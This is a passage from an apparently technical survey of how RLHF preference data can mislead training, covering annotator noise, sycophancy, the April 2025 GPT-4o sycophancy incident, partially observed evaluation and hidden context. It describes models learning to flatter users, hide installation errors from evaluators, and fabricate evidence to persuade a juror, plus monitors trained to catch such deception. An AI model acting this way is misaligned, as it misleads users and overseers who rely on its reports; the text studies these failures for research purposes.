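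To label each prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half of the annotators, instead of from everyone, changed the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. The headline figure of 18.7% seems to add these together (28 of 150), but filtering out the inconsistent annotators would change only 11.3% of the labels. Some of those changes would probably occur with any random half of the annotators, and the analysis doesn't include that baseline. Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, drawing 64% of them from the middle three of eleven harm levels, so labels in ordinary data should change less often.

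A more serious problem is how the analysis defines inconsistency. It measures how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, and divides this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. It doesn't use repeated questions. Suppose five prompts about computer security range from protecting a home network to attacking a hospital. One person rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and would give the same ratings if asked again. Another rates all five between 85 and 95. If both use the full scale elsewhere, the analysis counts the first person as inconsistent and the second as consistent. This may also explain why "inconsistent" annotators gave lower ratings on average, since a person who considers everything in a theme dangerous will have both a high mean and a low variance.

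So filtering by this measure probably removes some noise, but also some people who judge case by case and are more permissive. It wouldn't obviously remove any demographic group, since no trait that Ghafouri and colleagues tested usefully predicted inconsistency. Traits do predict the ratings themselves, however. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity rated prompts as more harmful, and that more educated people rated them as less harmful. Such traits explained only 2.3% of the variance alone and 6.9% with interactions between them, but that part of the disagreement is systematic. A filter based on repeated items would be fairer because it would remove only answers that people fail to reproduce. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether any of these filters produces a better reward model.

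Some researchers prefer to keep all the data and fit a richer model, for example with a separate β for each annotator. Such a model can discount the answers of a person who always answers at random. It helps less if most people are unsettled about some questions and clear about others, as the data suggest. It doesn't help with a bias that many annotators share, because a shared bias looks just like a preference.

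### From a slight tilt to a sycophantic policy

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is one such bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how it grows during training. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that the answer is probably yes. Some responses agree and others correct the user.

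1. **Comparisons.** Take every pair with one agreeing response and one correction, and compute the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one. The average is the tilt. If 55% prefer agreement in every pair, the tilt is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20.
2. **Reward.** With unlimited data and annotators who fit the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the average learned reward is higher for agreeing responses than for corrections by exactly the tilt.
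3. **Policy.** Suppose the reference policy agrees 30% of the time, and the reward depends only on whether a response agrees. After training with a KL penalty, the policy agrees 34% of the time at λ = 1, 54% at λ = 0.2, 76% at λ = 0.1 and 96% at λ = 0.05.

The annotators were almost evenly split, with 55% voting for agreement, but the policy ends up agreeing almost always. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the sycophancy comes from the preference data and not from a failure of reward modeling, since the reward model reproduces the annotators' choices perfectly. It is still misspecification relative to the intended behavior. The developer wants a reward that favors corrections, but no such reward can explain a majority vote for agreement if annotators are assumed to favor the response with the higher reward.

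With stronger optimization, the highest-scoring responses matter more than the average scores. If every agreeing response scores 1, while one correction in ten scores 5 and the rest score 0, training raises the rate of agreement at λ = 5 but lowers it at λ = 2, where optimization is stronger. A few excellent corrections can therefore reverse the drift toward agreement. Training could also shift toward agreement because of a few flattering responses with very high scores.

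Shapira and colleagues also show that the second step can fail if Bradley-Terry does not describe the annotators. In their counterexample, responses a and b agree with the user, c and d correct the user, and the reference produces them with probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%. Annotators prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so no scores can reproduce them. The tilt favors agreement by 0.316, but the best-fitting reward is on average 0.066 lower for agreeing responses than for corrections.

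Most of that tilt comes from the comparison between b and d, which has log-odds of 3.9. The scores can't match that value without contradicting the other two comparisons, and the comparison between b and c has more influence on the fit because c is three times as common as d. Annotators choose the agreeing response in only 48% of the mixed pairs, however, and the fitted model reproduces that share. The counterexample is less alarming because the reward has the same sign as the majority, even though it has the opposite sign from the average log-odds. Still, a developer who measures only the tilt may predict the wrong direction of drift.

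A further theorem limits how far the two can diverge. The learned gap is at least

tilt − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the average error of the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. This is a form of graceful degradation, but the factor in front of ε is about 11 at δ = 0.1 and about 101 at δ = 0.01. Even at δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that a tilt of 0.20 produces a positive gap only if ε is below 1.8 percentage points.

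Shapira and colleagues tested how often three open reward models favor agreement over correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections. Agreement got the higher average reward on 30–40% of prompts. They then had another model write N responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and decreased on the others. Part of the difference in reward may come from style, since the instructions that produced agreeing responses could also have made them more encouraging.

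They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with the user, just large enough to keep agreement at the reference policy's level. In the muscle example, the penalty is 0.20. The developer needs to know which users are mistaken and have a reliable detector of agreement. A policy trained against the detector may learn to exploit its errors. The penalty also doesn't remove any sycophancy the reference policy already had.

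### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the tilt is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, since people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer responses that share it. Chatbot users rate responses to their own prompts when they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained with these ratings as an additional reward signal. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Within two days the company decided this behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 and began a full rollback the next day.

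OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. Before the release, offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally but had no deployment test for it.

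This fits the mechanism well, although OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. The user trial was also a poor safeguard, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward signal measured. People who prefer a flattering model when rating single responses may well prefer it in a trial too. The testers' impressions were useful because they came from a different source. OpenAI has since said it will treat such behavior as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics look good.

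### Lowering β where bias is likely

Another repair keeps the biased comparisons but gives them less influence. A single lower β for the whole dataset can't do this, since it only rescales the learned reward. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead set β separately for each comparison:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

Here D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, θ is a threshold, and k controls how sharply β falls as D passes θ. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 has a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 has a β of 0.02.

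The estimate is for the response the annotator chose, not for the question, so any careful answers to a question that misleads most people keep their full influence. Because β depends on the choice itself, the probabilities of the two choices no longer add up to 1, which makes the method a way of weighting evidence rather than a new account of how people choose. For a single pair of responses, the correct one gets the higher reward if the votes for it have a higher total β than the votes against it. If biased votes outnumber correct ones three to one, the correct votes need an average β more than three times as high as the biased ones.

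Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information. They simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. The trained model then answered as follows:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Fixed β | about 1.7% |
| β set for each comparison | 67.6% |

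When biased votes outnumbered correct ones five to one, the method still reached 53.5%, compared with 1.8% for a fixed β. Accuracy on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed.

The gains depended on how accurately the judge detected the bias. For the 21 biases that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four where its accuracy was close to chance, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to correct the judge's systematic errors, and chose θ and k using questions with known answers. A developer therefore needs a list of the likely biases and some examples of each, and can't use the method to discover a bias that nobody has thought of.

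The experiment had no human annotators, and every question had a correct answer. On questions about values, a judge might label an unusual opinion as a bias and suppress it. Horter and colleagues recognize this danger of paternalism and defend the method only for errors that psychologists have documented well.

### Training and informing annotators

Developers can also change how annotators answer so that their answers better fit the assumed model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with short clips of a vehicle making deliveries on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Most RLHF methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. An alternative is that they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions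 are closer to the best available. A clip in which the vehicle collects a coin but drives away from the goal can have a relatively high total reward despite high regret.

In one experiment, researchers taught ten people to compare clips by total reward and ten to compare them by regret, while a control group of ten learned neither rule. Each person then judged 50 pairs. Both trained groups followed their rule more closely than the control group did. Training on regret also improved the learned rewards, but training on total reward did not. When people learned a rule on the delivery task and then judged a different game, only the training on total reward carried over, perhaps because regret takes more effort to work out.

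Developers using this approach need to choose a rule and have a practice task with known rewards, but they don't need to know how people are biased. The approach also assumes that annotators know what they want and only need to express it differently, so it doesn't help those who have no opinion. The evidence for chatbots is indirect, because most of their training compares single responses, where the two rules are largely the same.

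Even careful annotators may misjudge what the system can do. The main example in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. An annotator who believes the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road. If the trained car is clumsy, following that preference may send it over the edge. Dandekar and colleagues prove that the loss from such mistakes is at most δ/(1 − γ), where δ is the largest error in the annotator's beliefs about how well the system will do after each action. This bound is 10δ at γ = 0.9 and 100δ at γ = 0.99. The proof assumes noiseless preferences and a policy that can set its action in each state independently.

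In their simulations, an agent on a grid with cliffs sometimes moved at random, and simulated annotators held beliefs about how often it did so. Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of four settings. When the agent moved at random half the time, accurate beliefs led to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for annotators who expected perfect play. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, expecting perfect play led to a higher average return than accurate beliefs did (3.1 compared with 1.5).

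They also tested whether such beliefs affect real people. Participants watched a simulated car drive well, watched it crash, or saw no video, and then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. The analysis covered 46 people in each group. Those who had seen crashes made more cautious choices than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The study shows that beliefs about a system can change preferences. They did not train a policy on those preferences, so it doesn't show that better-informed annotators lead to a better driving policy.

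Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about a system's known limits and regularly showing them what its current version does. Annotators need accurate beliefs about the policy that will exist after training, and even the developer can only estimate what that policy will do. Because a single video can shift people's choices, a developer could also steer annotators by hiding failures. Dandekar and colleagues therefore advise showing a representative sample of the system's behavior, including its mistakes.

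## Evaluators who see only part of what the system did

An annotator can be careful, unbiased and sure of her values, and still prefer the worse of two results because she didn't see everything the system did. This happens more often as AI systems do more of their work out of sight, for example by running commands on a computer. If a reward model is fit as though she saw everything, her guesses about the hidden part are treated as evidence of her values. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out which behaviors training then rewards.

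### What training optimizes

In this model, a system passes through a sequence of states s with total reward, or return, G(s). The evaluator sees only part of this, such as a log file. She assigns a probability to each sequence that might have produced what she saw, and judges the result by its expected return under those probabilities, called the apparent return A(s). She is Boltzmann-rational with respect to A, so her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with A as the utility.

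The learner assumes the same formula with G in place of A, so when it divides the log-odds of her choices by β, it treats the resulting differences in apparent return as differences in true return. With unlimited data, it learns A up to a constant, and the policy then maximizes how good its results look. The derivation assumes that a given sequence always produces the same observations and that the learned reward can score whole sequences. DPO has the same problem because it fits the same choices.

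Because the learned reward reproduces the evaluator's choices exactly, held-out comparisons would not reveal the error. Some robots use a low estimate of β as a warning sign, but that check would not reveal it either.

If an idealized evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the results and reasons perfectly, her mistakes cancel out, and each policy's average apparent return equals its average true return. But training keeps changing the policy, so she would have to keep updating her beliefs to match.

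### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A sequence's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the same in the other direction. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to compare the trained policy with the truly best one:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the trained policy has a higher overestimation error than the best policy and also looks better.
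- **Overjustification** means that it has a lower underestimation error than the best policy but a lower true return. It pays to look good.

They prove that if training selects a policy that isn't truly best, and the best policy doesn't look equally good, the trained policy shows at least one of these failures. The proof uses the fact that, for any policy,

apparent return − true return = overestimation − underestimation.

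The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the left side is larger for the trained policy. Its overestimation must therefore be higher or its underestimation must be lower.

Neither definition mentions intentions. A system can show deceptive inflation without any concept of an evaluator, as long as training favored behavior that misleads her. Overjustification is harder to recognize as a failure because the evaluator ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

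### A hidden installation error

In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, software that needs those drivers. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also discard error messages, which increases the penalty for a failure to 6.

The evaluator sees only the log. If it shows the drivers and nothing about CUDA, either the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or it hid a failure, for a return of −5. Let q be the probability she gives to a hidden failure. Two of the settings that Lang and colleagues tested work out as follows:

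| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return (CUDA works 50% of the time) | Apparent return (q = 0.5) | True return (CUDA works 10% of the time) | Apparent return (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When CUDA works half the time, the agent should try it and log any errors. But a visible failure has a return of −4, while a log that omits CUDA looks like −2 to the evaluator. Hiding a failure therefore raises the return she perceives by 2 and lowers the true return by 1. Training selects the policy that hides errors, which is an example of deceptive inflation. The incentive disappears only if her q is above 5/6, or about 83%.

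When CUDA rarely works, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. A suspicious evaluator takes the resulting log as a sign of a hidden failure, so the agent attempts an installation that fails nine times in ten to show that it isn't hiding one. This behavior, called overjustification, loses 3.5 points. If CUDA works less than a third of the time, no level of suspicion leads to the best policy. The agent hides errors when suspicion is below 5/6 and makes the pointless attempt when it is above 5/6.

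Changing how the evaluator chooses doesn't always help. Suppose a real repair attempt usually works but sometimes visibly fails, while a fake repair always looks like a successful one. If the learned reward scores apparent success above visible failure, the agent gets the higher score most reliably by faking. If it scores visible failure higher, the agent does best by failing on purpose. Lang and colleagues construct a case with this structure, in which no rule for choosing between observations makes the real repair the best option.

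### When a correct belief model is enough

If the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly, it can look for rewards whose averages under those beliefs explain her choices. Lang and colleagues prove that this recovers the true return, up to a constant, unless two different returns have the same average for every possible observation. They call what remains undetermined the ambiguity.

In a second example, an agent has installed Python and can try to add NumPy, a Python library, but NumPy appears in the log only if the installation fails. If NumPy is absent, the agent either succeeded, with a return of 6, or never tried, with a return of 1. An evaluator who gives success a probability of 90% values such a log at 5.5. Standard RLHF then teaches the agent not to try, because not trying also produces this log and gets 5.5. A learner that knows the evaluator's 90% estimate can work out the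 value of success. Other logs, which she can interpret with certainty, show that not trying is worth 1, so success must be worth (5.5 − 0.1 × 1)/0.9, which is 6.

This works because the learner assumes that the return is a sum of Markov rewards. If it allowed any score for a whole sequence, ambiguity would remain whenever two sequences look the same to the evaluator. A restriction that can exclude the true target in other tasks therefore makes recovery possible here.

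The CUDA example does leave an ambiguity, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discards errors. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, her choices show only that their values average 10 points. Her choices fit a value of 10 for both cases, but they also fit 0 for an ordinary success and 20 for a success with errors discarded. A policy trained on the second pair of values discards errors, and no number of further comparisons would rule that pair out.

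In four simulated settings, two for each example, standard RLHF always chose a wrong policy, while a learner with the correct belief model chose the best policy in three of the four. That learner failed in the CUDA setting where the success rate was 50%. Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the other CUDA setting to luck, since the ambiguity remains there. They also show that some rewards consistent with a correct belief model lead to worse policies than ignoring the evaluators' limited view would.

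A small error in the belief model changes the values the learner infers. In the NumPy example, suppose the evaluator gives success a probability of 90% but the learner assumes 85%. The learner then infers a value of 6.3 for success instead of 6. If the evaluator gives success a probability of 10% and the learner assumes 5%, the inferred value is 11. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity and the error in the assumed beliefs is small enough, the error in the inferred return is at most proportional to the belief error. But the constant of proportionality can be very large when the beliefs come close to leaving an ambiguity.

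Nobody has a full description of what real annotators believe, and those beliefs differ between people. Lang and colleagues also point out that people don't form beliefs about the entire state of a computer, and probably think about only a few features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler option for evaluators who understand their observations as well as the model does. During training, developers give the reward model only what the evaluator saw. If the reward model later scores the full record, it may score a discarded error message as bad because such messages appeared in other training logs. This relies on the reward model generalizing to full records, which it was never trained on. If it still scores only logs, hiding errors continues to increase the policy's reward.

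### Rebuilding beliefs with an inexact model

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove a guarantee for reward learning from a finite number of comparisons, which they believe is the first of its kind. In their setting, preferences follow the beliefs that an ideal reasoner would form from the recorded observations and actions. The learner has the same record but reconstructs these beliefs using an estimated model of how hidden states change and what observations they produce. Each belief depends on the previous one, so errors can accumulate.

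They limit this accumulation with two measures of overlap, each between 0 and 1. κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next states that two different starting states can lead to under the same action. κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observations that two states produce. If

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1,

the expected error in the beliefs never exceeds 1/(1 − α) times the error added at each step, which is itself proportional to the error in the model's parameters. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.4, that factor is 2.3. If κ_P falls to 0.7, it is 6.3, and at 0.6 the guarantee disappears.

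The learner then fits a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is linear in known features. The bound on its error has two parts. The first shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The second is of order √ε, where ε bounds the average belief error along each trajectory, and more comparisons don't directly reduce it. To halve the second part, a developer has to cut ε to a quarter of its value. This part vanishes as ε goes to zero, but no fixed constant C keeps it below Cε for arbitrarily small ε, so the guarantee falls short of graceful degradation.

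Most of the bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the bound is about 10 for one step, 400 for three and 22,000 for five, though the true error may be far smaller.

The result holds only under several assumptions. The true dynamics must be in the model class, so "inexact" refers to estimation error, not a missing candidate, though Zolnouri and Cayci note that any other source of sufficiently accurate beliefs would also work. The overlap condition excludes the CUDA example, where κ_P is zero because the same command can lead to entirely different states. The theorem also doesn't cover an evaluator who is too optimistic about a silent log, because it assumes that preferences follow ideal beliefs. Finally, it bounds the error in the reward but doesn't yet cover the policy trained on that reward.

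### Ratings before and after the consequences

Sometimes the evaluator has to give feedback before the consequences of the system's behavior are known. A shopper who rates a sales assistant at the end of a chat has to guess whether the product will suit her, and the assistant has just influenced that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting the rating later. In its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the user decides and what happens next, and the evaluator sees this outcome before giving feedback. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the assistant can't improve its rating by distorting the predicted outcomes if the simulating model predicts them without reading the conversation.

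They trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small models from 2023 and 2024, to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger model simulated the user, the evaluator and the world, and supplied 11,000 comparisons for each task. In the shopping task, the assistant could see the features of three products, but the user could not. Utility was 0 if the user bought nothing and −1 if the product they bought didn't meet their requirement. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

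With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. One model told a user who needed an 8K screen that two of the products had one, when none did. The model trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two versions of Llama-3-8B:

| | Immediate feedback | Feedback with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
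| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of decisions regretted | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the ratings right after the chat would have found almost no difference between the models. The study was limited because its training preferences came from a language model and its participants shopped for assigned requirements instead of their own needs. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing further, so they would not have known to rate an assistant lower for wrongly talking them out of a good purchase. In general, hindsight corrects only for the consequences that the simulation includes.

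*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar divergence in models' language. In a shopping setting, more than 80% of responses received the top rating after RLHF, a 48% increase, but the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

### Training a model to persuade

Lang and colleagues assume that an agent can hide evidence but can't forge it, because what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the environment. A chatbot, however, can also assert something false. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model is trained solely to change someone's beliefs.

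The experiment used records of 1,221 criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. The model being trained played the prosecutor and could use only evidence from a fixed list. Another model played a juror and reported its probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

Before this training, Qwen3-4B raised a skeptical juror's probability from 0.10 by an average of 0.49, and the larger Qwen3-8B raised it by 0.37. Afterwards, the average increase was 0.86 for both models, and the number of fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. Qwen3-4B used false information in nearly every trial after training against the skeptical juror, compared with 73% after training against a neutral one, perhaps because honest arguments weren't enough to convince the skeptical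 juror. Fabrication also increased in two settings that the models hadn't trained on, selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

The models did not always identify their fabrications as false. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their invented claims were true, later versions made more mistakes than earlier versions did on the same claims, and they made more when asked mid-trial. So training can produce deceptive inflation, as Lang and colleagues define it, even if the model partly believes what it is saying.

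This is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the aim is a good response and persuasion is a side effect. The juror model also audited the arguments, so the counts depend on its judgment. Honest strategies such as logical appeals were also associated with larger belief shifts, but the reward did not favor them over dishonest ones. Teaching the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. The best results came from combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few clean demonstrations and penalties for misconduct.

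### Penalties based on the full record

Misconduct has to be found before it can be penalized. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a second model, the monitor, to read everything the agent did and report any deception. A verifier checks the report, and the agent loses reward if the report is correct. The monitor trains alongside the agent, so it can adapt as the agent finds new ways to deceive.

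Lang and colleagues' analysis implies that a worse policy can look best only if it gains at least as much from evaluation error as it loses in true return. In the CUDA example with a 50% success rate, hiding errors gains 1.5 and loses 0.5. Li and colleagues build on this to prove that the agent won't deceive at equilibrium if some truly optimal policy is honest, the verifier is perfect, and every deceptive policy's expected penalty exceeds its gain from evaluation error. Hidden failures occur in half of all CUDA attempts, so a penalty above 3 points for each one satisfies the penalty condition, although a penalty above 2 is enough to make logging errors the better choice. The result still holds with an imperfect verifier if its errors are too small to make a wrong report score better than a correct one and the penalties remain large enough.

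In experiments with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative. It also helped when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. Setting the penalty is harder outside such experiments, because a developer who doesn't know a policy's true return can't measure how much the policy gains from evaluation error.

The guarantee also covers only deception. When CUDA works 10% of the time and the evaluator is suspicious, the agent that makes a pointless attempt logs everything honestly. The monitor detects no deception, but the agent's true return is 3.5 points lower than if it had stopped.

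## Ratings whose purpose the model is not told

An evaluator's judgment can also depend on information that the reward model doesn't receive. Suppose one person compares chatbot answers for a customer service desk, where short answers are best, and another compares the same answers for a research assistant, where detail matters. If the dataset records only the question, the answers and the choice, the reward model gets contradictory data and no input that accounts for the contradiction. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a human judgment but is not an input to the reward model.

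Annotators may have different values, follow different instructions, react to the day of the week or make random errors. In each case, a reward that depends only on the answer can't match the utility that produced the choices, however large the network is.

### From comparisons to a Borda count

In the paper's model, option a has utility u(a, z) in context z. The evaluator knows z and picks whichever of two options has the higher utility, or flips a coin if they tie. The learner is given only p(a, b), the share of comparisons that a wins against b across all contexts. It then fits one score û(a) to each option with the Bradley-Terry formula.

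The fitted scores rank options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. It assumes unlimited data and lets the learner give any score to any option. If all pairs appear equally often, it goes as follows:

1. The fit picks the scores that make the observed choices most probable, so a tiny change in any one score brings no improvement. Setting the derivative with respect to û(a) to zero gives

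   average over c of σ(û(a) − û(c)) = average over c of p(a, c),

   where σ(û(a) − û(c)) is the fitted Bradley-Terry probability that a beats c, and c runs over all options, with a itself counted as a tie.
2. The right side is the Borda count of a. The fit therefore reproduces each option's average win rate, though it may get individual pairs wrong.
3. The left side is an increasing function of û(a), and it is the same function for every option. So one option scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

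If an option wins every comparison, its best-fitting score is infinite. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite without changing the ranking. The equation in step 1 is much older than language models, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. A real reward model only approximates the Borda ranking because its data is limited and a single network scores many prompts.

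Borda count is also a voting rule, and other rules would combine the same comparisons differently. It ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an option's Borda count equals its percentile among all options, averaged over contexts. A user's best answer gets the top percentile for that user whether it is slightly better than the rest or far better.

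### A message about college grants

The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users which responses they prefer. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less.

The paper gives no utilities for this story, so these numbers are invented. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit from a message about grants, because it wastes their time, and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 10. The message is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2 on average, but users prefer a response with it to one without it in only 20% of comparisons. The fitted reward for including it is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. If the low-income students gained 1,000 units instead of 10, the average would rise to 199.2 and the fitted reward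 would still be −1.39.

If the reference policy includes the message half the time, training with a KL penalty reduces that to 20% at λ = 1, 6% at λ = 0.5 and 0.1% at λ = 0.2. With full optimization, the outcome depends on what the learner had to work with:

| Data | What the chatbot learns to do | Average utility per user |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Never mention grants | 0 |
| Numerical ratings that measure utility | Always mention grants | 1.2 |
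| Comparisons and each user's income | Mention grants to low-income students | 2 |

The fit can go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. In a counterexample from the paper, 60% of users value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, while 90% of users value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values C at 2. The average values of A, B and C are 6, 2.8 and 2. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time, so every majority agrees with the averages. But B wins 65% of its comparisons overall and A wins only 60%, so the fit gives B the highest score.

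### What numerical ratings recover

Least-squares regression on numerical ratings works better. For each option, it learns the mean rating, because the mean has the smallest average squared distance from the ratings. With unlimited data, the learned reward is therefore the expected utility, and the option with the highest learned reward is the best that any system can choose without knowing the context.

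Siththaranjan and colleagues say that regression degrades gracefully in this sense, and a bound of the usual form holds. Each context has a largest amount by which any option's utility there exceeds that option's mean. Compared with a system that always knows the context, regression loses at most the average of these amounts over contexts. In the grant example, the bound is 0.2 × 8.8, or 1.76, and the actual loss is 0.8.

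No method can always recover expected utility from comparisons alone. The proof needs only two options and two equally likely contexts. Option A is always worth 0. Option B is worth 3 in one context and −1 in the other, so its average is 1. If B's values are instead 1 and −3, its average is −1. B wins half the comparisons in both cases, so a learner gets the same data and must give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

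*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a related result about prompts. Two people can agree on the better response to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. If one policy does better on one prompt and a second policy does better on another, comparisons of responses can't show which policy either person prefers. Asking how much each person would pay for the better responses can show this, provided that a dollar is always worth the same. That condition would fit the grant example poorly, because the students who gain most have the least to spend.

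Comparisons and regression produce the same ranking if the hidden context acts like ordinary noise. The theorem requires the options' deviations from their means to be independent and identically distributed, and to meet a mild technical condition that normal and uniform noise satisfy. In the grant example, the deviations aren't identically distributed, because the message's value varies between users while the value of leaving it out doesn't.

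Comparisons also work fairly well if the hidden context never changes utilities much. Suppose it never moves any option's utility by more than δ from that option's mean. If one option's mean utility is more than 2δ above another's, it beats the other in every context, along with everything the other beats in that context. It therefore has a higher Borda count, so the option with the highest Borda count has a mean utility within 2δ of the best.

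That guarantee no longer holds if the effect of the hidden context is small only on average. Suppose answer A is worth 100 to 99% of users and 0 to the rest, B is worth 3 to everyone, and a hundred other answers are worth 2 to everyone. A wins 99.00% of its comparisons and B wins 99.02%, so the fit ranks B first. Choosing B over A loses an average of 96 units per user, although A's value differs from its mean by only about 2 on average. Making the users who get nothing from A rarer and adding more answers worth 2 can make the ratio of the loss to that average difference arbitrarily large.

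The result for regression assumes that ratings measure utility on a common scale, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF* that people differ in what they mean by a 3 or a 4. If one annotator rates more generously than another, the difference disappears in comparisons but adds noise to ratings. A five-point scale also limits how strong a preference anyone can express. Suppose every student rates a response without the message at 3, while high-income students rate the message at 2 and low-income students rate it at 5. The message then averages 2.6, which is below 3, so regression drops it too. A scale without limits would fix this but would give more influence to anyone who exaggerates. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

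### Learning a distribution for each answer

If nobody recorded the context, a developer can at least try to detect it. Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of one score. In its mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the predicted probability that a beats b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

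where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A categorical version instead spreads probability over ten evenly spaced utility values. The spread represents disagreement between contexts rather than a shortage of data, so it needn't shrink as comparisons accumulate.

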